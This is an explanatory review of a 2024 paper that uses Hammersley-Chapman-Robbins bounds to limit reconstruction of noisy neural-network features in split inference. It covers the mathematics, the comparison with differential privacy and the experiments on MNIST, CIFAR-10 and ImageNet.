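# Chaudhuri and colleagues on keeping neural network inputs confidential with Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds

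## Hiding a network's input, and why the authors looked beyond differential privacy

A neural network that classifies images turns a picture into a long list of numbers and then computes a label from the list. Anyone who obtains the list can try to reconstruct the picture from it. *Guarantees of confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds* (2024), by Chaudhuri, Guo and three colleagues, all at Meta, examines how accurate the reconstruction can be if the picture's owner first adds random noise to the list. It uses an inequality that statisticians published in 1950 and 1951 to compute a lower bound on the error for a broad class of reconstructions. The researchers offered this bound as a guarantee of confidentiality that ordinary users could understand more easily than differential privacy, the standard mathematical definition of privacy in data analysis. In their tests, the bound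 was close to useful for small networks and useless for two standard larger ones.

### A phone, a photo and a server

Suppose someone wants a company's server to identify what is in a private photo on their phone. The photo is the input x, a list of pixel values x_1, x_2 and so on. The phone runs x through all the layers of the network before the final classifier, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last of these lists contains the features, a(x). The phone sends the features to the server, which runs the classifier on them and returns a label.

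Engineers call this arrangement split inference. Maeng, Kariyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information*, say its appeal is that a client can use a model too large for its own device without handing over raw data. Chaudhuri and colleagues split the network very late, so the phone does nearly all the work and could often finish the job itself. Splitting so late presumably makes most sense when the company wants to keep its classifier secret or run several classifiers on the same features.

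Even if the photo stays on the phone, someone may be able to reconstruct it from the features the phone sends. The attacker here is what security researchers call an "honest but curious" server, which follows the protocol and returns the right label but also tries to learn what it can. It knows the part of the network that runs on the phone, which is realistic if the company supplied that part. A simple attack starts from a random image, computes its features, and adjusts the image until its features match the ones the phone sent. Maeng and colleagues note that earlier attacks of this kind often recovered the original precisely.

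To disrupt the match, the phone adds an independent random number to each entry of a(x), drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and sends the server only the resulting noisy features. The server may have σ but not the random draws. Chaudhuri and colleagues call this procedure "dithering". A larger σ hides more of the photo but makes the label less reliable, and they use only amounts of noise that they consider to reduce accuracy only slightly.

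The phone could instead add noise to the photo itself. Chaudhuri and colleagues leave that case out because the error in the best unbiased reconstruction is just the added noise. When the phone adds noise to the features that the network computes from the photo, the reconstruction error for a given σ depends on how strongly those features respond to changes in the photo, so it has to be calculated.

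Here, a reconstruction is any estimate of x that the server computes from the noisy features. Its error has two sources, variance and bias. Suppose a pixel's true brightness is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the phone sends the same photo a thousand times with fresh noise each time. (The repeats are a thought experiment; the guarantee is for a single release.) One server's estimates average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so their variance is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. Another server answers 0.5 every time, so its variance is zero, but its average is off by 0.1, which is its bias. Mean squared error is variance plus squared bias, so it is 0.04 for the first server and 0.01 for the second.

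So the lazy server does better on this pixel without looking at the features. It would do badly on a pixel of brightness 0 or 1, but the example shows why a lower bound on the variance cannot hold for every possible estimate. In its simple form, the Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins (HCR) bound applies to unbiased reconstructions, whose average over the noise equals the true input, whatever that input is. Chaudhuri and colleagues treat requiring unbiasedness as equivalent to forbidding outside information about the photo, and call it "a reasonable yet significant restriction".

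### Where the inequality came from

The paper appeared as a preprint in April 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal with open peer review, published it that August. The five authors (Kamalika Chaudhuri, Chuan Guo, Laurens van der Maaten, Saeed Mahloujifar and Mark Tygert) are listed alphabetically, with van der Maaten under M, so the order doesn't indicate who led the work. The preprint's June 2024 revision lists Tygert as the corresponding author.

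In the 1940s, statisticians established the Cramér-Rao bound, a lower bound on the variance of unbiased estimates. It depends on how sharply the distribution of the observations changes when the unknown quantity changes by an infinitesimal amount, so it needs derivatives to exist. Khan (2003), in *A note on Hammersley's inequality for estimating the normal integer mean*, recounts that John Hammersley extended the inequality in 1950 to estimate an average that had to be a whole number, which cannot change by an infinitesimal amount. A year later, Chapman and Robbins (1951), in *Minimum Variance Estimation Without Regularity Assumptions*, independently followed the steps of the Cramér-Rao proof without differentiating. Their bound needs no smoothness, and it is never weaker than the Cramér-Rao bound and sometimes stronger.

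The use of this bound for privacy came from control engineering, where it was again chosen because the unknown was a whole number. In *Maximizing Privacy in MIMO Cyber-Physical Systems Using the Chapman-Robbins Bound*, Alisic, Molinari and colleagues (2020) consider a smart building whose sensors report temperature and carbon dioxide in each room. An eavesdropper on the sensor data knows how the building responds to its heating and ventilation controls. The eavesdropper wants to find the time step, a whole number, at which the controls changed, because this would reveal a resident moving from one room to another. Alisic and colleagues define the building's privacy as the lowest variance that any estimate of that time step can reach. For some combinations of control changes, this variance is infinite because the changes leave no trace in the measurements. In a later thesis, *Privacy of Sudden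 Events in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Alisic (2021) showed that systems with fast dynamics tend to disclose more about an event, while slow ones disclose information for longer.

In *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021) used the older Cramér-Rao bound to measure how much a trained model reveals about its training examples. Their measure, Fisher information loss, is a number η such that any unbiased estimate of a training value has variance of at least 1/η². They computed it for linear and logistic regression, where the derivatives are easy to compute. They thanked Tygert for "essential contributions to the ideas".

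The 2024 paper instead protects the input given to a network in use, after training has finished. Chaudhuri and colleagues also changed the mathematical tool, going back to the Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bounds because deep networks often contain operations with kinks, where no derivative exists, and because Fisher information takes a lot of computation to evaluate for a large network.

### What differential privacy promises

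Differential privacy grew up around another problem. A hospital holds a dataset D with many people's records and wants to publish some statistic or model M(D), with randomness mixed in. Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors proposed in 2006 to judge such a release by how much any one record could sway it. In the form that is now usual, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

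for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs. With ε = 0.1, an outcome that has a 10 percent chance with someone else's record in the data has at most about an 11 percent chance with yours. The term δ, normally tiny, is an allowance for rare outputs that break the ratio. Nobody who sees the release can conclude much about whether your record was in there, whatever else they know.

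The phone has no dataset, only one photo. The definition still works if the whole photo counts as the single record:

Pr[noisy features of x ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[noisy features of x′ ∈ S] + δ

for any two photos x and x′ that the phone might hold. This is a drastic demand, because the server has to tell a cat from a truck by those same features. A little arithmetic shows how drastic. Take ten equally common classes, with ε = 1 and δ = 0, and pick any one photo as a reference. Its chances of receiving each of the ten labels add up to 1. For a photo of any class, the chance of the right label is at most e times the reference photo's chance of that same label. The ten chances of a right answer therefore add up to at most e, about 2.72, and average accuracy cannot exceed 27 percent. Accuracy of 90 percent needs an ε of at least 2.2, at which point the definition tolerates ninefold differences in probability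 between one photo and another.

### The case for an error floor

The preprint mentions differential privacy only in passing, but the journal version adds a passage giving four reasons why Chaudhuri and colleagues prefer a lower bound on error. These reasons are more open to dispute than the mathematics around them.

Chaudhuri and colleagues say that differential privacy aims at anonymity, preventing anyone from re-identifying a person in the data, whereas the HCR bound directly limits how accurately an attacker can reconstruct the input. That fairly describes the origins of differential privacy, but differential privacy can also limit reconstruction. If any two photos produce nearly the same noisy features, nobody can reconstruct either of them with much accuracy.

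Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-Preserving Instance Encoding Using Fisher Information*. They used Rényi differential privacy, a variant that limits an average of the probability ratios between two inputs. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the version they chose guarantees that an unbiased attacker's mean squared error is at least 1/(4(e^ε − 1)). They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. They then split the network in the middle and compared two ways of setting the noise to guarantee the same minimum error. For a minimum of 0.01, a typical error of a tenth of the brightness range, the network was 87.5 percent accurate with noise set by Fisher information and 33 percent accurate with noise set by differential privacy. Even for a minimum of 0.00001, a typical error smaller than one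 brightness step in an ordinary digital image, differential privacy lowered accuracy by almost 30 points.

The drawback is real, but the comparison measures only part of the protection differential privacy provides. Differential privacy had to protect every possible photo, and its guarantee also holds against attackers who use biased estimates or want something other than a copy of the picture. The Fisher-information lower bound on reconstruction error covers only the photo at hand and attackers who use unbiased estimates. Maeng and colleagues show that differential privacy is a very inefficient way to provide this narrower protection.

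Chaudhuri and colleagues' most discussed reason for looking beyond differential privacy is ease of interpretation. They write that users may need to know the exponential function and have a feel for the relative sizes of probabilities to make sense of ε and δ. They consider variance "meaningful to virtually anyone", and also provide pictures for readers who find it hard to interpret. To make these, they add noise of the size given by the bound to a test image, and present the result as the best that an attacker without prior information could recover. Most phone users would find it easier to judge whether a face is recognisable in such an image than to interpret ε = 2.

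The error floor applies to a company "without prior information", a condition the user cannot check. A user who looks at the grainy picture will take it for what the company could see, but a company that knows roughly what photos look like may be able to see more. Charest and Drechsler (2026), in *Differential Privacy and its Application to Survey Data*, a paper largely about the difficulties of using the method with surveys, describe differential privacy as offering guarantees that "do not depend on unverifiable assumptions". The gain in readability therefore seems smaller than Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest, because the easier-to-read number comes with a condition that is easier to miss.

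They also value the HCR bound because it adapts to the data. Differential privacy has to hold for the worst case, including unrealistic photos, while the HCR bound uses the actual photo and so can give a stronger guarantee. Hannun and colleagues had made the same argument for Fisher information, and their experiments show that individual examples differ in how much they leak. In a model trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the zeros generally leaked more, and the examples that leaked most were oddly drawn.

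But a guarantee computed for one photo does not apply to the next, so the phone would have to compute a new lower bound for every picture, and its owner could not know in advance how safe the service is. Hannun and colleagues themselves credit differential privacy with avoiding the "just a few" failure, in which a method protects most people and exposes the rest. Maeng and colleagues' 2023 paper suggests measuring how much each input leaks as it arrives and handling the ones that leak too much separately, which would help as long as the measurement stays on the phone.

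The measurement can itself leak information, because it is computed from private data. In the experiment with zeros and ones, the values of η formed separate humps for the two digits, so someone who learned only η could make a decent guess at the digit. Maeng and colleagues found that the photos with the highest leakage scores tended to have simple shapes and strong colour contrast. A phone that published its floor alongside the features would therefore give the server a hint about the photo, and the bound does not account for that hint. Adjusting σ to each photo would also give a hint if the server could estimate σ from what it received. Fixing σ beforehand and keeping the floor private avoids both problems, but then only the phone's owner can see the guarantee.

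Lastly, the bound can give an error floor for small parts of an input, such as one pixel or one frequency, meaning the strength of one of the wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine texture, that add up to the picture. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that differential privacy typically works at the coarser level of whole records. The definition does not strictly require this, because one can choose which inputs must be hard to tell apart. A variant called metric differential privacy relaxes this requirement the further apart two inputs are. The error floor is still more practical here. According to Maeng and colleagues, metric differential privacy is workable only when the phone's part of the network is extremely simple, such as blurring or a single layer. For an arbitrary deep network, the calculation is NP-hard, which makes it infeasible in practice.

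When they measured leakage pixel by pixel, again with Fisher information, they found that the outline of a frog and the tyre of a car leaked more than their surroundings. A viewer would recognise the object by those parts. Even a high lower bound on the error in reconstructing a single pixel gives less protection than it appears to, because an attacker who knows that neighbouring pixels tend to match can estimate that pixel from the ones around it.

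## The bound and how it is calculated for a network

The HCR bound gives the minimum error of an unbiased reconstruction when two different photos produce nearly the same noisy features. Suppose photos A and B differ at one pixel, whose brightness is 0.2 in A and 0.8 in B. For simplicity, suppose also that the noisy features take only two values, "common" and "rare", and that the rare value occurs 1 percent of the time for A and 2 percent of the time for B. If the server's estimate of the pixel is unbiased, it must average 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The rare value occurs only 1 percentage point more often for B, so the estimate after a rare value must be 60 higher than the estimate after a common one (0.01 × 60 = 0.6). The estimates for photo A then have a standard deviation of about 6, although the pixel's brightness can only lie between 0 and 1.

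### The inequality and its proof

The HCR inequality applies the same reasoning to any pair of inputs. The short proof below follows *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (Guo, Karrer and colleagues, 2022), which uses the bound to protect a model's training examples. Three of that paper's four authors later co-wrote the 2024 paper.

Let p(y) be the probability density of the noisy features y when the input is x, and q(y) their density when the input is x + h. The perturbation h is a hypothetical change to the photo, which nobody actually makes. Let T(y) be a server's estimate of the pixel x_k. Because T is unbiased, it averages x_k under p and x_k + h_k under q, so the two averages differ by

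h_k = ∫ (T(y) − x_k) (q(y) − p(y)) dy.

Subtracting the constant x_k inside the integral changes nothing, because p and q both have a total probability of 1. Multiplying and dividing by p(y) turns the integral into an average over the noise for the real photo:

h_k = E[(T − x_k) (q/p − 1)].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of the average of a product is at most the product of the two average squares:

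h_k² ≤ E[(T − x_k)²] · E[(q/p − 1)²].

The first factor on the right is the variance of T. Dividing by the second gives the HCR inequality:

Var(T) ≥ h_k² / E[(q/p − 1)²].

Statisticians call the denominator the chi-squared divergence. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For the rare and common signals it is about 0.0101. Dividing 0.6² by 0.0101 gives a variance of 35.6, or a standard deviation of about 6, as found above. Chapman and Robbins remarked that their inequality also follows from a more general result by Barankin. They proved it only for a single unknown number, but the same idea extends to a whole photo.

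The proof uses unbiasedness at only two inputs, x and x + h. If x + h is not a possible photo, for instance because it would make a pixel darker than black, the bound holds only for servers that would also be unbiased on that impossible photo. For a biased server, the numerator is the square of the change in its average estimate between x and x + h, which may be zero. This is why the usable forms of the HCR and Cramér-Rao bounds leave out attackers with prior knowledge, as Bourne and Allison (2026) point out in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*.

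### Gaussian noise

With Gaussian noise, the noisy features of x and x + h have the same bell-shaped distribution around two different centres, a(x) and a(x + h). The gap between the centres is the feature change, z = a(x + h) − a(x). Gaussian noise looks the same from every direction, so Chaudhuri and colleagues rotate the coordinates until z lies along one axis, which reduces an integral over thousands of features to an integral over one. If Z is the noise along that axis and ‖z‖ is the length of z (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), then

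q/p = exp((2Z‖z‖ − ‖z‖²) / 2σ²).

This ratio averages 1, and its square averages exp(‖z‖²/σ²). The average of (q/p − 1)² is therefore exp(‖z‖²/σ²) − 2 + 1, and the bound becomes

variance of the estimate of x_k ≥ h_k² / (exp(‖z‖²/σ²) − 1), for every perturbation h.

The network affects the result only through z. Running the network twice, on x and on x + h, gives a lower bound for every pixel at once. A useful perturbation changes the photo a lot and the features very little. Because of the exponential, large feature changes quickly make the bound too small to be useful. The denominator is 1.7 when ‖z‖ equals σ, 54 at 2σ and about 8,100 at 3σ.

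### Three small examples

For a network with one pixel, one feature a(x) = 0.1x, and noise of σ = 0.05, changing the pixel by h changes the feature by 0.1h, so the lower bound on the variance is h² / (exp(4h²) − 1). The bound is 0.019 for h = 1, the change from black to white, and 0.15 for h = 0.5. As h approaches zero, it approaches 0.25, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.5. No higher bound is possible, because the server can multiply the noisy feature by 10 to get an unbiased estimate of the pixel with a variance of exactly 0.25.

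As h shrinks toward zero, the bound approaches the Cramér-Rao bound. When u is small, exp(u) − 1 is almost equal to u, so the bound approaches σ²h_k²/‖z‖², and z depends only on the derivatives of the features. If the features are a linear function of the input, shrinking h always raises the bound, because exp(u) − 1 is larger than u for every positive u.

For other networks, a large perturbation can give a far higher bound than a small one. Let a(x) = sin x, and let the true input be 0. The sine has a slope of 1 there, so the Cramér-Rao bound is σ². But sin 2π is also 0, so h = 2π gives z = 0, which makes the denominator zero and the bound infinite. An infinite bound means that no unbiased estimate exists, since a server's estimates cannot average 0 for one input and 2π for another when both inputs produce the same distribution of noisy features. The protection this offers depends on what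 the server knows. If x is a pixel value between 0 and 1, a server that knows this can rule out 2π and, when σ is small, estimate x with an error of roughly σ.

A photo has many pixels, and changes to different pixels can cancel out. Suppose there are two pixels, x1 and x2, and the features are x1 + x2 and x1 + 1.1·x2. The table gives the floor for x1 from three perturbations, each multiplied by the same tiny number.

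| Perturbation h | Feature change z | Floor for x1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | σ²/2 |
| (1, −1) | (0, −0.1) | 100σ² |
| (2.21, −2.1) | (0.11, −0.10) | 221σ² |

Changing x1 alone shifts both features. Raising x1 and lowering x2 by the same amount leaves the first feature unchanged and barely changes the second. The last row gives the best possible bound, because a server can estimate x1 without bias, with a variance of (121 + 100)σ², by taking 11 times the first noisy feature minus 10 times the second.

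Chaudhuri and colleagues' Cramér-Rao formula is based on changing one pixel at a time, so here it would give σ²/2, which is too low by a factor of 442. *Classical asymptotics in statistics*, a chapter of lecture notes, points out that working coordinate by coordinate generally gives a weaker result than the full Cramér-Rao bound, which inverts the whole Fisher information matrix. Guo and colleagues also avoid the inversion, to save computation. Their lower bound on the average error per entry is the number of entries divided by the sum of the matrix's diagonal. For the two pixels, this is 0.48σ², whereas the inverted matrix gives 210.5σ².

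### Searching for a good perturbation

Nobody can find the best h for a real photo by inspection. For small perturbations, z is approximately Jh, where J (the Jacobian) is a table of derivatives with one row per feature and one column per pixel value. Chaudhuri and colleagues look for an h that makes ‖h‖ large relative to ‖z‖. Their Algorithm 1 has these steps:

1. Draw a random z, with one number per feature, that is short compared with the noise.
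2. Find the h for which Jh comes closest to z, in the sense of least squares.
3. Run the network on x + h and subtract a(x) to get the true feature change.
4. Rescale this feature change to the length of the original z, and go back to step 2 with it as the new target.
5. After several rounds (they suggest ten), keep the last h and its true feature change.

They repeat the whole procedure from 25 random starts and keep the highest floor.

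Step 2 starts with a small feature change and works back to a photo change that would produce it. Where the features respond weakly, the photo change has to be large, which strengthens the bound. This calculation is difficult because the Jacobian J is so large. Even for a small colour image with 3,072 values and as many features, it has more than nine million entries. Paige and Saunders, in *LSQR*, describe a least-squares method that doesn't need J itself, only a way to multiply J or its transpose by a given vector. Automatic differentiation, which software uses to train networks, computes both products.

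The inequality holds for every h, and step 3 computes z from the network itself instead of relying on the linear approximation, so even a bad h yields what Chaudhuri and colleagues call "a perfectly rigorous guarantee". The highest of 25 valid floors is also valid. But a bad h gives a lower floor than a better one would, so a low floor may mean either that the features really expose the photo or that the search missed a better perturbation.

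The search may not work as Chaudhuri and colleagues describe. They write that repeating the steps will approximately minimise the ratio of ‖z‖ to ‖h‖, but in the two-pixel example repetition changes nothing if step 2 is exact. Starting in the direction z = (1, 0) gives h = (11, −10), with a floor of 121σ². The true feature change is (1, 0) again, so every later round has the same target as the first. Starting at (0, 1) gives h = (−10, 10), and the floor stays at 100σ². The search reaches 221σ² only if the random start points along (11, −10).

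With two features, 25 random starts will probably include one close to that direction, but with hundreds of features they will not. In a linear network with n pixels, n features and an invertible J, a random start solved exactly gives, on average, only 1/n of the best variance floor for any one pixel. For n = 784, the size of the smallest network Chaudhuri and colleagues tested, the best of 25 starts typically reaches less than 1 percent of that floor, or less than a tenth in terms of standard deviation. A standard method called inverse iteration would use h instead of z to find a new perturbation h′, by solving JᵀJh′ = h. One round raises the two-pixel floor from 121σ² to 220.9σ².

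In practice, each round changes h because real networks are not linear and LSQR usually stops before reaching the exact solution. But nothing in the procedure ensures that these changes move h towards its best value.

When many perturbations fit the target equally well, LSQR returns the shortest, as Paige and Saunders note. The shortest solution leaves out any component that has no effect on the features, even though such a component would by itself make the floor infinite, as with the sine. These components are likely to be common in networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero, because a unit whose input is well below zero stays at zero when the photo changes slightly. If a network has as many features as pixels and some of the features are stuck at zero, then some combination of small pixel changes leaves every feature unchanged. For each pixel in that combination,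 the true HCR bound is infinite, but the algorithm returns a finite number.

### The link to Rényi differential privacy

The exponent ‖z‖²/σ² also appears in the literature on differential privacy. The Rényi divergence of order α between distributions q and p is

D_α = log E[(q/p)^α] / (α − 1),

where the average is over p. For α = 2 it is the logarithm of the average squared ratio, which for Gaussian noise is exactly ‖z‖²/σ². Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proposed using this divergence to define privacy: a mechanism qualifies if D_α stays below a fixed ε for every pair of neighbouring inputs. For two Gaussians whose centres are a distance μ apart, the divergence is αμ²/2σ². *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) includes this formula in a development for Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, and extends it to many dimensions by treating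 each entry as a separate Gaussian release.

Rényi differential privacy of order 2 thus sets an upper bound on ‖z‖²/σ² for all pairs of inputs, whereas the HCR bound uses the actual value for one pair, x and x + h. Guo and colleagues used this connection to derive a lower bound on the error. They replace ‖z‖²/σ² in the exponent with ε and choose the largest h_k that the range of the data allows. A pixel in the middle of the range from 0 to 1 can move by only 0.5, so h_k² is 1/4, which gives the bound 1/(4(e^ε − 1)) that Maeng and colleagues used in their comparison. For an age between 0 and 100 and ε = 2, the lower bound on the standard deviation of an unbiased estimate is almost 20 years.

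Covering all pairs lowers the floor considerably, even in the simplest case. When x runs from 0 to 1, the feature 0.1x changes by up to 0.1, so with σ = 0.05 the ceiling ε is 4 and the floor is 0.0047. The HCR bound with a small h gave 0.25, about 54 times as much. Guo and colleagues show that the gap can grow without limit. If the phone only adds noise to a number, the lowest variance of an unbiased estimate is σ² regardless of the number's range, but the floor from Rényi differential privacy falls toward zero as the range widens.

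### Sending the same features again

If the phone sends the same features m times with fresh noise each time, ‖z‖²/σ² becomes m‖z‖²/σ². Mironov proves more generally that limits on Rényi divergence add up over successive releases. The server can average the m copies to get the equivalent of a single copy with noise σ/√m. For the feature 0.1x, a hundred copies lower the best floor on the variance from 0.25 to 0.0025, so the floor on the standard deviation drops from half the brightness range to a twentieth of it.

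For a fixed perturbation the floor can fall much faster, because m is in the exponent. With h = 1 it drops from 0.019 to 0.0003 after one repeat, and the phone would have to search for a smaller h to get a useful figure. Extra copies make no difference only where z is exactly zero. A phone that has to resend a photo after a failed connection can avoid lowering the floor by storing the noisy features and resending them unchanged. This doesn't help with a burst of nearly identical photos, because each one has its own features and needs its own noise.

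## What the tests on three image collections showed

Chaudhuri and colleagues computed lower bounds for four combinations of network and image collection. MNIST contains small grey scans of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has small colour photos in ten classes, and ImageNet has larger photos in a thousand classes. They trained small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they downloaded two standard pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and Swin-T, a small transformer for images. In the table, "inputs" is the total number of colour values across all pixels.

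| Images and network | Inputs | Features | Images tested | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-layer network | 784 | 784 | 10,000 | 97.9% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 3,072 | 3,072 | 2,500 | 70% | 50% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24,843 | 25,088 | 128 | 57% | 54% |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | 24,843 | 37,632 | 128 | 64% | 54% |

### Floors as histograms and pictures

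Chaudhuri and colleagues used a discrete cosine transform to split each image into wave patterns of different frequencies. They then computed a lower bound on the standard deviation of any unbiased estimate of each pattern's strength, rather than of each pixel's value. There are as many patterns as pixel values, and the transform leaves the total squared error unchanged.

One set of histograms shows the lower bounds for every pattern in every tested image. A second set covers only the broadest patterns (the lowest 8 × 8 frequencies for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the lowest 32 × 32 for ImageNet), which presumably matter most for recognising what is in a picture.

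For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Chaudhuri and colleagues also turned the floors into pictures. Starting with the original image, they randomly added or subtracted the floor for each pattern, with equal probability. They then converted the result back into pixels and clipped any values darker than black or brighter than white.

Chaudhuri and colleagues made these pictures from the originals, which an attacker doesn't have, and ran no attack on any of the networks. The error in the pictures is a lower limit for any unbiased estimator, and possibly none can reach it. The coin tosses make the error look like grain, whereas a real attacker's errors could look like smears or false edges.

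The four results are hard to compare because the paper's text gives neither σ nor a typical floor for any of the tests, although the code is public. The histograms also use different units. A floor of 1 is about 31 percent of the black-to-white range for MNIST and 50 percent for CIFAR-10.

The search for a perturbation started from feature changes whose length was 1/200, 1/500 or 1/1000 of σ, and Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the choice of size made little difference to the results. At these sizes, ‖z‖²/σ² is at most about 1/40,000, so the HCR formula gives practically the same number as its Cramér-Rao limit. The tests therefore did not cover large perturbations that barely change the features, like the one in the sine example.

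### Digits and small photos

On MNIST, the noise raised the error rate from 2.1 to 4.9 percent. Chaudhuri and colleagues judged the bounds "significant yet ineffective", because nearly every pixel in a scanned digit is almost pure black or pure white, and an attacker who knows this can remove the noise by rounding.

Suppose an attacker's estimates have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Rounding each estimate to 0 or 1 gives the wrong answer only if the error is more than 0.5 in the wrong direction. That happens for about 0.6 percent of pixels, or five of the 784, and the mean squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.006. With a standard deviation of 0.5, rounding would still get 84 percent of the pixels right. The Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bound doesn't apply to the rounded picture, because rounding is biased. For example, it would turn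 a mid-grey pixel black or white.

Rounding to two values doesn't work on colour photos, which have many intermediate shades. For CIFAR-10, Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that the lower bounds were "on the precipice of guaranteeing that decent reconstructions of the original images are impossible". This is their most encouraging result, but it came with the largest loss of accuracy, as adding noise raised the share of photos the network mislabelled from 30 percent to half.

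Chaudhuri and colleagues write in the abstract that in all cases they considered only amounts of noise that cause "little degradation in the accuracy of classification". That is fair for MNIST and ResNet-18, which lost about 3 points each, but hard to reconcile with the 20 points lost on CIFAR-10, or even the 10 lost by Swin-T. The discrepancy matters because, for perturbations this small, the lower bound on the standard deviation is proportional to σ, so halving the noise to save some accuracy would also halve a bound that was already not quite high enough.

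The CIFAR-10 network was also a weak classifier even without added noise. Maeng and colleagues reached 92.7 percent accuracy on the same photos with ResNet-18. In the journal version, Chaudhuri and colleagues say they also tried ResNet-18 and Swin-T on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but left out the results because the bounds were about as ineffective as on ImageNet. In the abstract, they attribute the failure to standard networks pretrained on ImageNet, and these extra tests suggest that the networks matter more than the photos.

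### ImageNet

Chaudhuri and colleagues shrank each ImageNet photo to 91 × 91 pixels and then enlarged it to the 224 × 224 that the networks expect. This kept the number of unknown values slightly below the number of features. A full-size photo has 150,528 values, six times as many as ResNet-18 has features, so different photos would produce identical features and no unbiased reconstruction of the whole photo could exist. The tests therefore measure how well the noise protects a 91 × 91 photo, not a full-size one.

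The lower bounds on reconstruction error guaranteed very little protection for the thumbnails. When Chaudhuri and colleagues added errors as large as the bounds to the photos, the altered photos looked the same as the originals, so the researchers did not print them. They called the ResNet-18 bounds "useless for all practical purposes" and said much the same of the Swin-T bounds.

They considered 128 photos more than enough to establish this, which seems right for bounds that were so low throughout. But the sample is small for measuring accuracy. ResNet-18's 3-point loss is about four photos out of 128, so the true loss from the noise could be noticeably higher or lower.

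### Why a weak floor is not a successful attack

Chaudhuri and colleagues' calculation doesn't establish their claim that the noisy ImageNet features allow "full reconstructions that are imperceptibly different from the input images". The calculation gives a lower bound on the reconstruction error, and a small bound doesn't rule out a good reconstruction but doesn't show that one is possible either. If the bound is 0.001, the best attack might have an error of 0.001 or 0.5.

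The bounds may be low because the features expose the photo. If every visible change to a photo moves the features by much more than the noise, an attacker with enough computing power may be able to recover the photo almost exactly. A network that has to distinguish a thousand classes also may not tolerate enough noise to hide the photo.

But the search for h could also account for part of the contrast between the small networks and the large ones. For linear networks, the search typically falls short in standard deviation by a factor of about 13 with 784 inputs, 25 with 3,072 and 70 with 24,843. A factor of 70 would turn an invisible error of one brightness step out of 255 into an error of more than a quarter of the whole range. These factors are only a rough guide to real networks.

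For ResNet-18 there is a more specific reason for doubt. Its features are ReLU outputs, and it has only 245 more of them than a shrunken photo has values. If more than about 1 percent of the features are stuck at zero for a given photo, the true HCR bound is infinite for some wave patterns, and the search doesn't detect this. This doesn't explain the results for Swin-T, which has 12,789 more features than input values and doesn't use ReLUs.

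Attacks on other networks suggest what can be recovered in practice. Maeng and colleagues trained a neural network to reconstruct CIFAR-10 photos from ResNet-18's noisy features. Some versions, especially those in which the phone ran most of the layers, resisted the attack well despite weak Fisher-information bounds. Chaudhuri and colleagues had the phone run even more of the layers.

Even without noise, published attacks on late layers have often recovered much less than a near-perfect copy of the input. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, recovered colours and rough contours from the higher layers of a network trained on ImageNet. *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks* (2021) describes an attack on RepVGG, another image classifier. The attack recovered pictures of a recognisable class from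 the last convolutional layer, but only the main colour from the fully connected layer after it.

These results don't show that the photos are safe either, because a better attack could do more. The 2024 tests leave open whether anyone could reconstruct the ImageNet photos. They show only that this method could not rule that out with these networks and this much noise.

### Sending fewer features

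Chaudhuri and colleagues conclude that the HCR approach appears to be "ineffectual on its own", and suggest combining it with the cruder measure of sending fewer features. In all four tests, the network had at least as many features as inputs. With fewer features than inputs, nobody could recover every pixel value from the features alone, even without noise.

ResNet-18's 25,088 features are 512 types of feature, each measured at 7 × 7 positions in the photo. The standard network averages each type over the 49 positions before classifying, so the classifier uses only 512 numbers. The phone could easily do the averaging and send just those.

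The phone can average the features before adding noise without reducing accuracy. Averaging 49 independent noise values with standard deviation σ leaves noise with standard deviation σ/7, so if the phone adds noise of that size to each of the 512 averages, the classifier receives the same mixture of signal and noise as before. The server also gets no new information, because it could already compute the 512 noisy averages from the longer list. Sending all 25,088 features gives an attacker extra information that the classifier doesn't use.

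That information seems useful for reconstruction. For *Tensor feature hallucination for few-shot learning* (2021), researchers trained one network to rebuild images from ResNet-18's full set of features and another to rebuild them from the 512 averages, without noise in either case. The images rebuilt from the full set looked closer to the originals.

With 512 features and 24,843 inputs, there are more than 24,000 independent ways to change a photo slightly without changing the features, at least to a first approximation. The HCR bound would be very high or infinite for any wave pattern that these changes affect. But the bound would apply only to attackers whose estimates are unbiased, and Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities.

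Chaudhuri and colleagues say in the journal version that their results illustrate how the bounds work better with fewer features. The small networks did have fewer features and better bounds, but they also had different designs, different images and possibly different amounts of noise. None of the four tests changed the number of features in one network while holding accuracy constant, which would be needed to isolate the effect of feature count.

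Chaudhuri and colleagues used ImageNet networks that nobody had adapted to noise, and a network trained to tolerate it might have reached a much higher floor at the same accuracy. The closest evidence comes from Maeng and colleagues, who inserted a layer that compresses the features before the phone sends them, added noise during training, and rewarded the network for features that stand out from the noise. When they split ResNet-18 late, these changes raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78 to 92 percent at the same Fisher-information bound, and from 34 to 88 percent at a bound ten times as strict. They made several changes at once, so the gain from compression alone is unclear.

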